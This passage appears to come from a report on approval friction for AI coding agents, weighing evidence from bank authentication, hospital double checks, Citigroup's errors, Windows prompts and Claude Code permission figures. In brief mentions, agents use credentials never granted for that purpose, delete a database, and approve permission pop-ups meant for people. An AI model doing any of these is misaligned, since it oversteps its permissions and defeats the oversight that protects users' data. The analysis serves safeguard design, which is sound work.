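Dynamic linking ties evidence that a person was present to the exact action they were shown. Confirmation tokens from OpusDNS, the domain-name service, each match one exact action but cannot show that a person saw it. An ordinary fingerprint check shows that a person was there, but not what they saw. With dynamic linking, the developer's phone would display "Permanently delete customers-2 from the live server", and the approval would work only for that deletion.

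The phone should get this text from the cloud host, not from the agent. The text also has to describe the effect of the action, which is harder for commands than for payments, because an amount and a payee cover most of what a payment does. A proof linked to the exact command would not have saved the database in Antipov's account, because the command looked like a comparison.

Linking does nothing for people whom somebody has deceived. Ruth's code would have matched the account that the caller gave her.

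### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The most recent European figures are in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. It covers nearly all of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the EEA was about twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to retailers whose payment firm was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

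Among credit transfers, which move money directly between bank accounts, the authenticated ones instead had the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB think this is because banks can skip the check on some payments that criminals rarely target, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts or payments companies make through secure systems.

An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. A bank handles 900,000 low-risk transfers without authentication, and nine are fraudulent. It also handles 100,000 high-risk transfers, which would include 100 frauds without authentication. The bank authenticates these transfers and stops 50 of the frauds. The authenticated transfers still have 50 times the fraud rate of the others (one in 2,000 against one in 100,000), even though authentication halved their fraud rate.

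The same bias could make the card figures understate the benefit. Banks can also skip authentication for card payments they judge low-risk, but they are liable for unauthorised payments when they do, so they have a reason to choose carefully.

Other differences could exaggerate it. The EBA and ECB suspect that criminals target payments that are likely to escape authentication. If so, part of the gap reflects fraud that has moved to easier targets, and the gap would shrink if those targets disappeared. Fraud also took 0.091% of the money in remote card payments but 0.007% in face-to-face ones, so a different mix of the two could by itself widen or narrow the gap. Banks reported about a quarter of their unauthenticated remote card payments as outside the scope of the rules, a share that the EBA and ECB consider high enough to investigate.

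In the report, card payments to retailers outside the EEA had about 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones. Missing authentication cannot explain the whole difference, because authenticated payments also had a much higher fraud rate outside the EEA than within it. The card data are consistent with authentication reducing fraud, probably substantially, but they do not measure by how much.

One exemption resembles the "always allow" option in agent products. Customers can authenticate once to add a payee to a trusted list, then pay them without authenticating again. Fraud accounted for roughly 0.004% of the money sent this way, compared with 0.001% for all credit transfers. The lower figure includes many large, safe company payments, so the comparison is only weak evidence that trusted lists cause fraud. It is still a reason to hesitate before letting one fingerprint check authorize everything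 an agent does afterwards.

In around 90% of the card fraud that remains, by value, the criminal made the payment, often with stolen card details. Authentication is well suited to stopping this. But in credit transfers, criminals increasingly persuade the customer to pay. Such manipulation made up 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% in 2023, while total credit-transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion. These figures imply that losses through manipulation rose from about €1.3 billion to nearly €1.9 billion, while all other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

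In its press release on the report, the EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that countering the manipulation of customers will require new measures. The trend seems to have continued in Belgium, where fraudulent bank transfers rose by about 47% in 2025, to roughly 128,000, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026). In many of them, criminals posed as a bank or company and convinced people to send the money themselves.

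Agents can cause harm in both of these ways. The agent at PocketOS used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose, much as a thief uses stolen card details. A developer who believes an agent's wrong description of `customers-2` will re-authenticate, just as the deceived customer does.

### When proof becomes routine

Asking users to re-authenticate more often does not necessarily make the proof more reliable. NIST prefers sessions to constant requests for credentials because those requests encourage workarounds, such as software that remembers a PIN the user should enter each time. The service then receives proof that looks fresh, although nobody has just entered the PIN.

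This is official guidance, not an experimental result. The habituation studies described earlier give some reason to expect that people will start to scan a finger without reading the screen, but those studies tested warnings and pop-ups, so they do not show how quickly this would happen.

A fingerprint scan can still keep out an impostor when the developer habitually scans without paying attention, because a thief at the keyboard lacks the developer's finger. That habit becomes dangerous when someone else triggers the request and the real developer answers it. Criminals who have stolen a password exploit this by sending repeated sign-in requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could abuse its ability to trigger prompts. They also note that a service that demands stronger proof from some users may reveal which of them have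 powerful access and are worth attacking.

The standard lets software keep prompts rare. It can keep using the morning's token for routine work and use a newer one only where a service requires it. The agent could then read logs and run tests all day without interrupting the developer, who would see a fingerprint request perhaps once a week. A request that arrived while the agent was supposed to be fixing a login problem would surprise the developer, and that surprise might do more than the scan to make them read it.

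### Proof that an agent cannot supply

Re-authentication works only if a person answers the request. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating phones sometimes granted permissions that their tasks did not need. An agent that answers pop-ups to finish a task may also answer those meant for people. Approval therefore has to come through a trusted device outside the agent's control, as Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) argue in *I-HITL*.

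That favours a separate phone or security key over anything stored on or delivered to a computer the agent controls. NIST's highest level includes two of the necessary features, a secret key that cannot leave the device and a deliberate act by the user. However, many security keys have no screen, so the person pressing the button has to trust the computer's description of what they are approving. A phone can show the action separately and link the proof to it, provided the agent cannot also operate the phone.

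This kind of re-authentication fits the third view best, because it limits who can act in the developer's name without relying on the developer to be alert. There is little evidence that it makes people think again, which is what supporters of friction hope for. A fingerprint check still stops an agent from deleting a database while the developer is out of the room, even though critics are right that giving the fingerprint can become a habit.

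## Does a second approver add an independent judgement?

A fingerprint check can prove that the developer approved the deletion of `customers-2`, but not that the decision was right. A second approver might catch a mistake. The nuclear two-person rule and Google's multi-party authorisation both rely partly on one person noticing what another has missed. How often that happens depends largely on whether the two people tend to miss the same things.

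### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose each approver misses 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, the second approver catches 90% of those the first misses, so 1% of all harmful requests get past both.

In practice, two colleagues may have had the same training, read the same description and looked at the same confusing screen. Statisticians would measure their tendency to miss the same errors as a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both people always miss the same errors. If each person misses a share *p*, the share that both miss is

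*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

One way to read the formula is that the second approver copies the first in a share ρ of cases and checks the rest independently. Both then miss a share *p* of the copied cases and *p*² of the others. With *p* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, both miss 5.5% of all cases. A third approver who copied the first in the same half of cases would reduce that only to about 5.05%.

The second approver can also make the first less careful. People tend to put less effort into a task they share, which psychologists call social loafing. If both approvers relax because the other is there, and each misses 30% of the actions they should reject, together they miss 9% even when their errors are independent, which is hardly better than one careful person.

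| Who checks | Each misses | Everyone misses |
|---|---|---|
| One careful approver | 10% | 10% |
| Two careful approvers, independent | 10% | 1% |
| Two careful approvers, ρ = 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% |
| Two relaxed approvers, independent | 30% | 9% |
| Two relaxed approvers, ρ = 0.5 | 30% | 19.5% |

When approvers tend to miss the same things, a much smaller drop in each one's care cancels the benefit of having two. At a correlation of 0.5, two approvers who each miss 17% do no better than one who misses 10%.

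### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, studied this practice on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

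The researchers distinguished independent checks, in which two nurses make separate judgements, from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, such as the dose they have just worked out. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of these a primed check and 1.0%, or 36 doses, an independent one. The other 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

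For these doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Westbrook and colleagues concluded that primed checks were no better than a single check. The data are also compatible with a modest benefit, because the comparison group had only 231 doses, those given without a full double check. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence would have helped.

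Voluntary checks looked better. When nurses did a double check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the errors were potentially less severe. A nurse who chooses to ask for help may be unsure about something specific, which gives the colleague a question to answer. But careful nurses, who would make fewer errors anyway, may also ask more often.

Other research gives double-checking only limited support. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in a systematic review that IVTeam summarises, found 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those showed fewer errors with double-checking. They judged the evidence insufficient and noted that most studies had not examined whether the checks were independent. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses in a simulation identified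 more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

The benefit can also be small relative to the effort. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older trial with 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses under single-checking and 2.12 under double-checking. At those rates, it takes about 1,160 double checks to prevent one error. Checks in Westbrook's study took an average of 6.4 minutes, so preventing one error would take about 124 hours. Green and colleagues' identity check took 1.5 hours per error prevented, but addressed a different type of error.

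### What happens when the checks really are independent

A later experiment avoided the problem of primed checks by requiring the nurses to work separately. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, while pairs who double-checked independently caught 77.7%.

The improvement is real, but much smaller than two independent judgements would produce. If each nurse had missed 33.7% of the errors independently, the pair would have missed 11.4% and caught 88.6%. The actual result matches the formula with a correlation of about 0.49. The second nurse caught only about a third of the errors a single nurse would have missed. Reduced effort may explain part of the shortfall, because two nurses who each missed 47% of the errors independently would have produced the same result.

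Experience seemed to make a large difference:

| Nurses | Caught alone | Caught with an independent double check | Expected from two unrelated judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Less than five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Among experienced nurses, double-checking gave nearly as much benefit as two fully independent checks would. Among less experienced nurses, it appeared to catch fewer errors than a single check, though that difference could easily be chance. If the drop was real, correlation between the two checkers' judgements can't explain it, because a second checker who copied every answer would leave the result unchanged. The nurses would have had to check less carefully, and there is some evidence that they did. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

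Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* attributes such results to social loafing and questions whether hospitals should keep mandatory double-checking. It describes a hospital evaluation in which staff stopped mandatory double checks of high-risk drugs and followed 4,417 children over 40 months. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase. Fatal drug errors are so rare that a change would be hard to detect among so few patients, but the evaluation suggests that the old checks had been preventing little.

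Nurses also skip parts of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training simulation in which hospital staff had to find planted errors before giving an opioid, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose. The main obstacles identified in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't necessary. The paper also warns that a completed record does not prove that the second nurse thought about the drug. Similarly, two names in an approval log do not prove that the second approver thought about the action.

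### Two people and one faulty machine

Another problem with two approvers is that both may rely on what the agent tells them. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps when a machine gives bad advice. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering the red zone, and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce an event six times, and six other times it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

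On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Having a partner did not significantly change either number. If partners had judged the wrong recommendations independently, and each recommendation had been equally hard to resist, the pairs should have followed only about 1.8 of the six. With 48 pairs, the experiment would probably have detected a difference that large, though it could have missed a smaller one.

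The aid seems to have caused many of the errors. In another experiment in Skitka's report, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of six events, while students whose aid gave no alert for the same events missed 2.44. A partner who relies on the same aid is likely to miss the same events.

The experiment was an imperfect test of a second approver because the co-pilot could not press the buttons, so the pilot made the final decision. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, but a colleague who receives the request to delete `customers-2` will usually be busy with something else too.

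Skitka and colleagues also tried two forms of mild friction. They told some participants that they must verify every recommendation, and displayed the word "Verify" beside each recommendation for half of them. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Training that explained people's tendency to rely too heavily on automation did help. Participants who received it followed 2.59 wrong recommendations on average, against 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the automation failed to announce, perhaps because it is harder to notice that a machine has missed something than to doubt what it recommends.

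### Citigroup's Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent nearly $900 million because it also repaid the loan principal, most of which was not due for another three years.

Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" review. One contractor entered the transaction, a second checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, explained in his findings how all three missed the error.

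1. The bank's loan software, Flexcube, could not easily make the interest payment by itself. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would not leave the bank.
2. To do this, they had to set three fields to the wash account. The contractor set only the one labelled "principal".
3. The second contractor and the manager also believed that this one field was enough. The manager approved the transaction and noted that the principal was going to the wash account.
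4. Before completing the transaction, the software warned that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. It did not say how much. The team expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning seemed to fit, and the second contractor continued.

This was a mistake rather than a slip, because all three people held the same false belief about the software. If each had independently missed 10% of errors, only one error in 1,000 would have got past all three. But the second and third people were checking whether the entry matched the plan. It did, so their checks added almost nothing against an error that came from a shared belief.

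According to the software's manual, all three fields were necessary, so someone who worked through it separately could have found the problem. A simpler safeguard would have been to display the total about to leave the bank, because an approver could tell $900 million from the intended $7.8 million without understanding Flexcube. This would not be certain to work, since Citigroup's trader later ignored a correct total in the $444 billion case, but the Revlon team had no total to check.

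One of the contractors noticed the problem during a routine review the next day, but the team at first suspected a software fault. By then the lenders had the money, and some refused to return about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but Citibank won its appeal in the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), as Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's case record.

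### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup made a far larger error in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to the Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a report from the Financial Times, a sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

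A second official, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after Citigroup posted the credit, and the bank reversed the transaction several hours later.

Each case involved three people, so the number of people does not explain the different results. The third employee noticed that the bank's account balances were wrong. Balances show the effect of a transaction, so this employee did not need to know what anyone had typed or why. The trader in the $444 billion case also discovered the error through a system that measured results.

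The third employee's discovery was useful because the credit could still be reversed. The money had moved only between Citigroup's own ledgers. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that, according to the bank, it could not have made a payment of that size. Somebody also found the Revlon error within a day, but by then the money was in other people's accounts.

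These cases cannot show how often second approvers fail, because the errors they correct rarely make the news. The Irish Times reports that Citigroup had ten "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so Citigroup cannot be reliably compared with its competitors.

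### Two people in European law

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act makes a second person compulsory for remote biometric identification systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other characteristics with a database. An example is software that compares a face from security-camera footage with pictures collected from the internet. Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint is not covered, because the phone only verifies that the user is who they claim to be.

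An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement resembles the Air Force's standard for a nuclear team.

A wide exception lifts the two-person requirement for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception can remove the second check where an error would be especially serious. Other human oversight duties would still apply.

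The requirement is also not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reports that an amending law published in July 2026 postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the date as 2 December 2027.

The word "separately" suggests that lawmakers wanted two judgements, but the article neither prohibits the second person from seeing the first one's answer nor requires the two to use different evidence. Two trained people who look at the same blurred photograph beside the same software match may both mistake a similar-looking stranger for the suspect. Asking one of them to check where the suspect was that day would probably reveal more than another look at the face.

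Article 14 also requires organisations to be able to make overseers aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI. Skitka's training result gives this requirement some support, since awareness was the only thing in the experiment that reduced how many wrong recommendations people followed.

### Making the second check independent

The second approver needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If the developer and a colleague both rely on the agent's description of `customers-2`, an error in it can mislead them both. The colleague should instead see the developer's original instruction and the database's own records. As in the Revlon case, it would also help to describe the action's effect in terms that require no knowledge of the software, such as "this will delete 40,000 customers' orders".

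The colleague should also answer before seeing what anyone else has decided. Most approval systems instead forward a request that the developer has already accepted. A better system could ask the colleague which database is obsolete and compare the answer with the agent's proposal. If the colleague named `customers-1`, the software would stop the deletion, even if neither person realised that they disagreed. Such a system would take some effort to build, and it would not help if both people had heard the same false rumour about `customers-2`.

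Finally, a second judgement takes time. If each second approval took 6.4 minutes, as the nurses' checks did, checking all 10,000 of the company's yearly requests would take 1,067 hours and cost about £64,000, which is a lot to spend on preventing at most £100,000 of harm. Checking only the 100 riskiest would cost £640. A colleague with 40 approvals waiting will not take six minutes over each, whatever the policy requires, so a company that wants independent checks has to ask for few of them.

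Critics of friction are largely right about second approvals as organisations usually run them, because the second person tends to confirm the first one's answer. Supporters have better evidence for having experienced people check separately, although even then the pair misses a good deal. The third view depends least on these results, because it holds that the main purpose of a second approver is to stop anyone from acting alone.

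## Does friction lead people to disable safeguards?

A colleague with forty approvals waiting may rush through them, but a developer tired of prompts can turn them off.

People respond to unwelcome friction in four main ways. They can approve requests without reading them. They can work around the safeguard, for instance with a script that types whatever database name the prompt displays. They can grant standing permission for a whole class of actions, so that the agent no longer asks about them. Or they can switch the safeguard off.

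Of these responses, only clicking through leaves the safeguard in place. The agent still has to stop before each action, and a developer who has approved forty requests unread might notice something odd about the forty-first. With the script, the name still gets typed, but the developer no longer has to look at it, which was the purpose of the typing step. With standing permission, or with no safeguard at all, the agent can delete `customers-2` before the developer knows about it.

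Disabling some safeguards matters more than disabling others. Someone who never reads confirmation prompts loses little protection by turning them off, but far more by removing a second approver or a 48-hour delay.

### Permission prompts in Windows

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista, an early large-scale test of whether people would tolerate confirmation prompts. Before Vista, the only account on most home computers had full administrator powers, and so did every program that ran in it. Fathi explains in *User Account Control* that Vista gave programs ordinary powers by default. When a program needed to change the system, Windows switched to a protected screen and asked the user to approve.

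The magazine *Maximum PC* wrote that most users turned User Account Control (UAC) off almost immediately. Microsoft responded in *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) with data from 9 million sessions in late 2007. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%.

About one session in eight therefore ran without it, a large share for a security feature but far from a majority. The increase could mean that people were getting used to the prompts, or that enthusiasts, who tend to buy new software first and know how to change its settings, made up a shrinking share of users.

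Clicking through prompts was much more common than disabling them. Fathi reports that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the approvals do not prove carelessness. But in a Microsoft laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared.

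Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied a small sample of 45 Windows users and concluded that 69% did not use UAC correctly. All 45 worked from administrator accounts, and 91% did not know the security benefits of using a more restricted account. The 69% includes every kind of incorrect use, not only turning UAC off, so it does not contradict Microsoft's finding that most people left the feature on.

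It probably stayed on partly because the off switch was, in Fathi's words, "admittedly hard to find", and partly because the prompts became rarer, falling from 50% of sessions to 33%. Part of that fall came from people installing less software as a computer gets older. But software makers also rewrote their products so that they no longer needed administrator powers, and the number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. The prompts had annoyed users into complaining, and the complaints seem to have done more good than the users' answers to the prompts.

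Windows itself caused about 40% of the remaining prompts, and people who disliked the prompts could only choose between all of them and none. For the next version, Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* announced a default setting that asked only when programs tried to make changes, not when users changed Windows settings themselves.

### Barcodes on the doorjamb

Hospital staff often cannot switch a safeguard off, so they work around it. Many hospitals require nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug before giving a dose. The software checks both scans against the doctor's order and raises an alarm if they do not match.

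Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

Nurses sometimes skipped a step, such as scanning the patient, and sometimes met the computer's requirements without checking anything. Staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs and supply cupboards, or wore them on their belts and sleeves, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. A nurse who had to give four tablets might scan one packet four times, although another packet could contain a different drug. Some staff muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients. Where the rules required a second nurse to confirm a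 risky drug, that nurse sometimes did so as a formality.

The computer records cover a different behaviour, the official override, in which a nurse records a dose without a confirming scan and gives a reason. Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients. These were the main reasons, along with one that might have been expected to be common:

| Reason the nurse gave | Medication overrides | Patient overrides |
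|---|---|---|
| It would not scan, with no further explanation | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Dose or form supplied did not match the order | 1,098 | – |
| Flat battery, broken scanner or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Patient in isolation, away from the ward or similar | 259 | 703 |
| Scanning was slower or harder than other methods | 35 | 12 |
| All overrides with a classifiable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

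The reasons overlap a little, and the table omits some small ones. Most of the remaining reasons involve a check that did not work. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, labels reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it, and pharmacies sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40 mg tablet.

Hardly anyone blamed slowness, but people have an obvious reason not to write "I was in a hurry" in a hospital record, and "would not scan" is easy to enter. Koppel and colleagues combined all their sources and linked slow or difficult scanning to 14 of the 15 workarounds.

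The override rate is also a poor measure of how often nurses evaded the check. It includes many doses that a nurse had good reason to give without a scan. It omits every scan of a barcode on a doorjamb, because the computer recorded those as successful. The developer's script would cause the same problem if it typed database names, because the company's logs would show perfect compliance.

Even so, the scanners seem to have been worthwhile. Over a later year, 23,828 alerts at the same four hospitals apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient. Based on the one month of override records, nurses overrode the check about 19 times for each correction. Staff might have noticed some of the errors anyway, but removing the scanners because of the workarounds would probably have prevented many of these corrections.

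Koppel and colleagues doubted that more rules would help and wanted hospitals to make the proper procedure easier than the workaround. The patient-safety organisation ECRI still listed these workarounds among its ten main concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Caution Urged Around Barcode Medication Administration Workarounds* (2024).

### Standing permission for coding agents

Users of coding agents don't need to hide a barcode up their sleeve, because the products let them waive the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's coding agent as of June 2026:

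- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking.
- 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The rules were often much broader than they looked. According to Anthropic, 5% of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python. These appear to be percentages of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one.

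Letting an agent run Python without approval is dangerous because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. Suppose the developer gets tired of approving tests, all of which run in Python, and tells the agent to stop asking about Python. The developer means to permit only tests, but the agent can now write a short Python program that sends the cloud host a request to delete `customers-2`, and run it without a prompt.

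Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that many users set up such rules for convenience. It describes two ways to escape approval fatigue. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little harm, but users have to configure it for each new capability, and giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. The other is to start the agent with the "dangerously skip permissions" option, whose name evidently deters few people. This option requires no upkeep but offers no protection.

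The 62% includes both people who work in bypass mode every day and people who once clicked "don't ask again", perhaps for something harmless. The 25% counts sessions, so it could come from a fairly small group. If one user in ten always used bypass mode and started three times as many sessions as the average other user, that group would account for a quarter of all sessions.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier blocks risky actions and lets the rest through. This gave the company a reason to emphasise how badly prompts were working, but it also had evidence from a test in which 1,053 people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Auto mode became the default for many users in August, so the share of sessions that start in bypass mode may have changed since.

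### Whether people did this only where it was safe

The June figures do not show what the agents could reach. A session in which a developer skips every prompt counts equally toward the 25% whether it runs on a disposable test machine with no passwords on it, where skipping is sensible, or on a computer with access to `customers-2`, where it is not. The figures also do not show how often a waived prompt would have stopped any damage.

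Developers say they take risk into account. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Participants were generally comfortable with low-risk access that had clear limits, and more reluctant to allow destructive actions or access to sensitive data. They also considered the environment the agent was working in. But they applied less scrutiny when they were short of time or trusted the agent, neither of which makes a deletion less harmful.

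*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Bad code usually stays in the project, where someone can find it later, but a deletion may leave no trace in the code.

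Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers and relied on self-reports, and "at least one type of action" could mean something as mild as reading a file. The survey therefore does not show how many people waive prompts for dangerous actions, but it makes it harder to assume that only careless or ill-informed people do.

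Trust is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some people may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That can work for a badly planned piece of code but is much less useful against a deletion that takes one command.

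People seem to be poor at writing permissions in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than asking them about each action or having an AI model review it. But when asked, participants still explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only mean that the person is tired of being asked.

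### An alert that was hard to escape

If people disable safeguards that are easy to disable, an obvious response is to build safeguards they can't disable. Doctors in Philadelphia tried something close to this in 2006. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians went ahead with the order.

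Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to continue with the phone calls or to get a "nearly hard stop". According to Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, the software blocked the second drug and directed the clinician to cancel the first or, if the antibiotic was urgent, to call the pharmacy. Clinicians could get past the alert without a call only by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular type of pneumonia, which they did seven times.

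The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times clinicians in the other group would have triggered one. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though it was still higher in the alert group at the end.

The university's ethics board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to half of the clinicians, but after about six months it stopped the trial. In the alert group, one patient had waited a day for warfarin, another had waited three days for it, and a third had waited three days for the antibiotic. A fourth, who was critically ill, had not received the antibiotic as a preventive treatment. The alerts in that group concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 had received a drug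 they needed late or not at all. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm.

As Strom and Schinnar acknowledge, the trial did not establish that the alert did more harm than good, because the researchers had not counted the bleeds it prevented. The researchers also counted the alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic and the delay was dangerous. A study of agents would make the same mistake if it counted every refused deletion as a disaster averted, including one that would have freed a full disk while orders were failing.

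Individual clinicians could not turn this safeguard off, so the institution turned it off for them. Similarly, if an approval rule that staff cannot bypass keeps a company's website down for a night, the company may well remove the rule for everyone.

### What makes people switch friction off

None of these studies varied one feature of a safeguard at a time, so explanations of why people disable safeguards have to rely on comparisons between very different settings. Four features stand out in those comparisons.

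The most obvious difference between Vista's prompts and Claude Code's is how often they appear. Vista's appeared in between a third and half of sessions, and one session in eight ran without UAC. Claude Code users can face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, and a quarter of sessions started without the prompts. Developers also know more about settings than most home users do, which could explain much of the gap. But the same Claude Code users respond differently to rarer requests, rejecting only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This is partly because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but it also fits the idea of a compliance budget that small demands use up.

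Frontier Economics found no clear sign that people used instant transfers less when British banks concentrated friction on riskier payments. But bank customers cannot switch the checks off, so this suggests only that the checks did not drive them away from instant transfers.

False alarms give people a good reason to ignore warnings. The nurses' logs record many stops unrelated to a wrong patient or drug, and much of the software that triggered Vista's prompts did not need administrator privileges. Fixing the barcodes and the software removed friction without weakening protection.

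How hard a safeguard is to turn off also seems important, and designers can change that directly. Microsoft hid its switch, while a Claude Code user can skip every prompt with one option at the start of a session, and the safer sandbox takes more work. Designers can make turning off a safeguard harder, as Apple does by requiring an hour's wait before anyone can turn off Stolen Device Protection away from home. They can also limit what a waiver covers. Auto mode ignores standing rules as broad as the Python one while it is running, though users can still leave auto mode.

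Blocked work is the most dangerous cause of evasion, because the person may be right to evade the safeguard. A nurse whose patient is dying should give the drug even if its barcode is torn and won't scan. Making the safeguard harder to disable does not help in such cases, and the Philadelphia trial shows the harm that can result when the legitimate way past a block is too slow.

The critics' prediction therefore holds for frequent prompts that users can waive for themselves, but less well for rare friction, which people have little reason to disable. The third view offers the best solution, which is to ensure that the person inconvenienced by the most important safeguards cannot remove them alone. For example, a developer who runs the agent with every prompt turned off should still need a colleague's agreement to shorten the cloud host's delay on deletions.

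## When emergency overrides become routine

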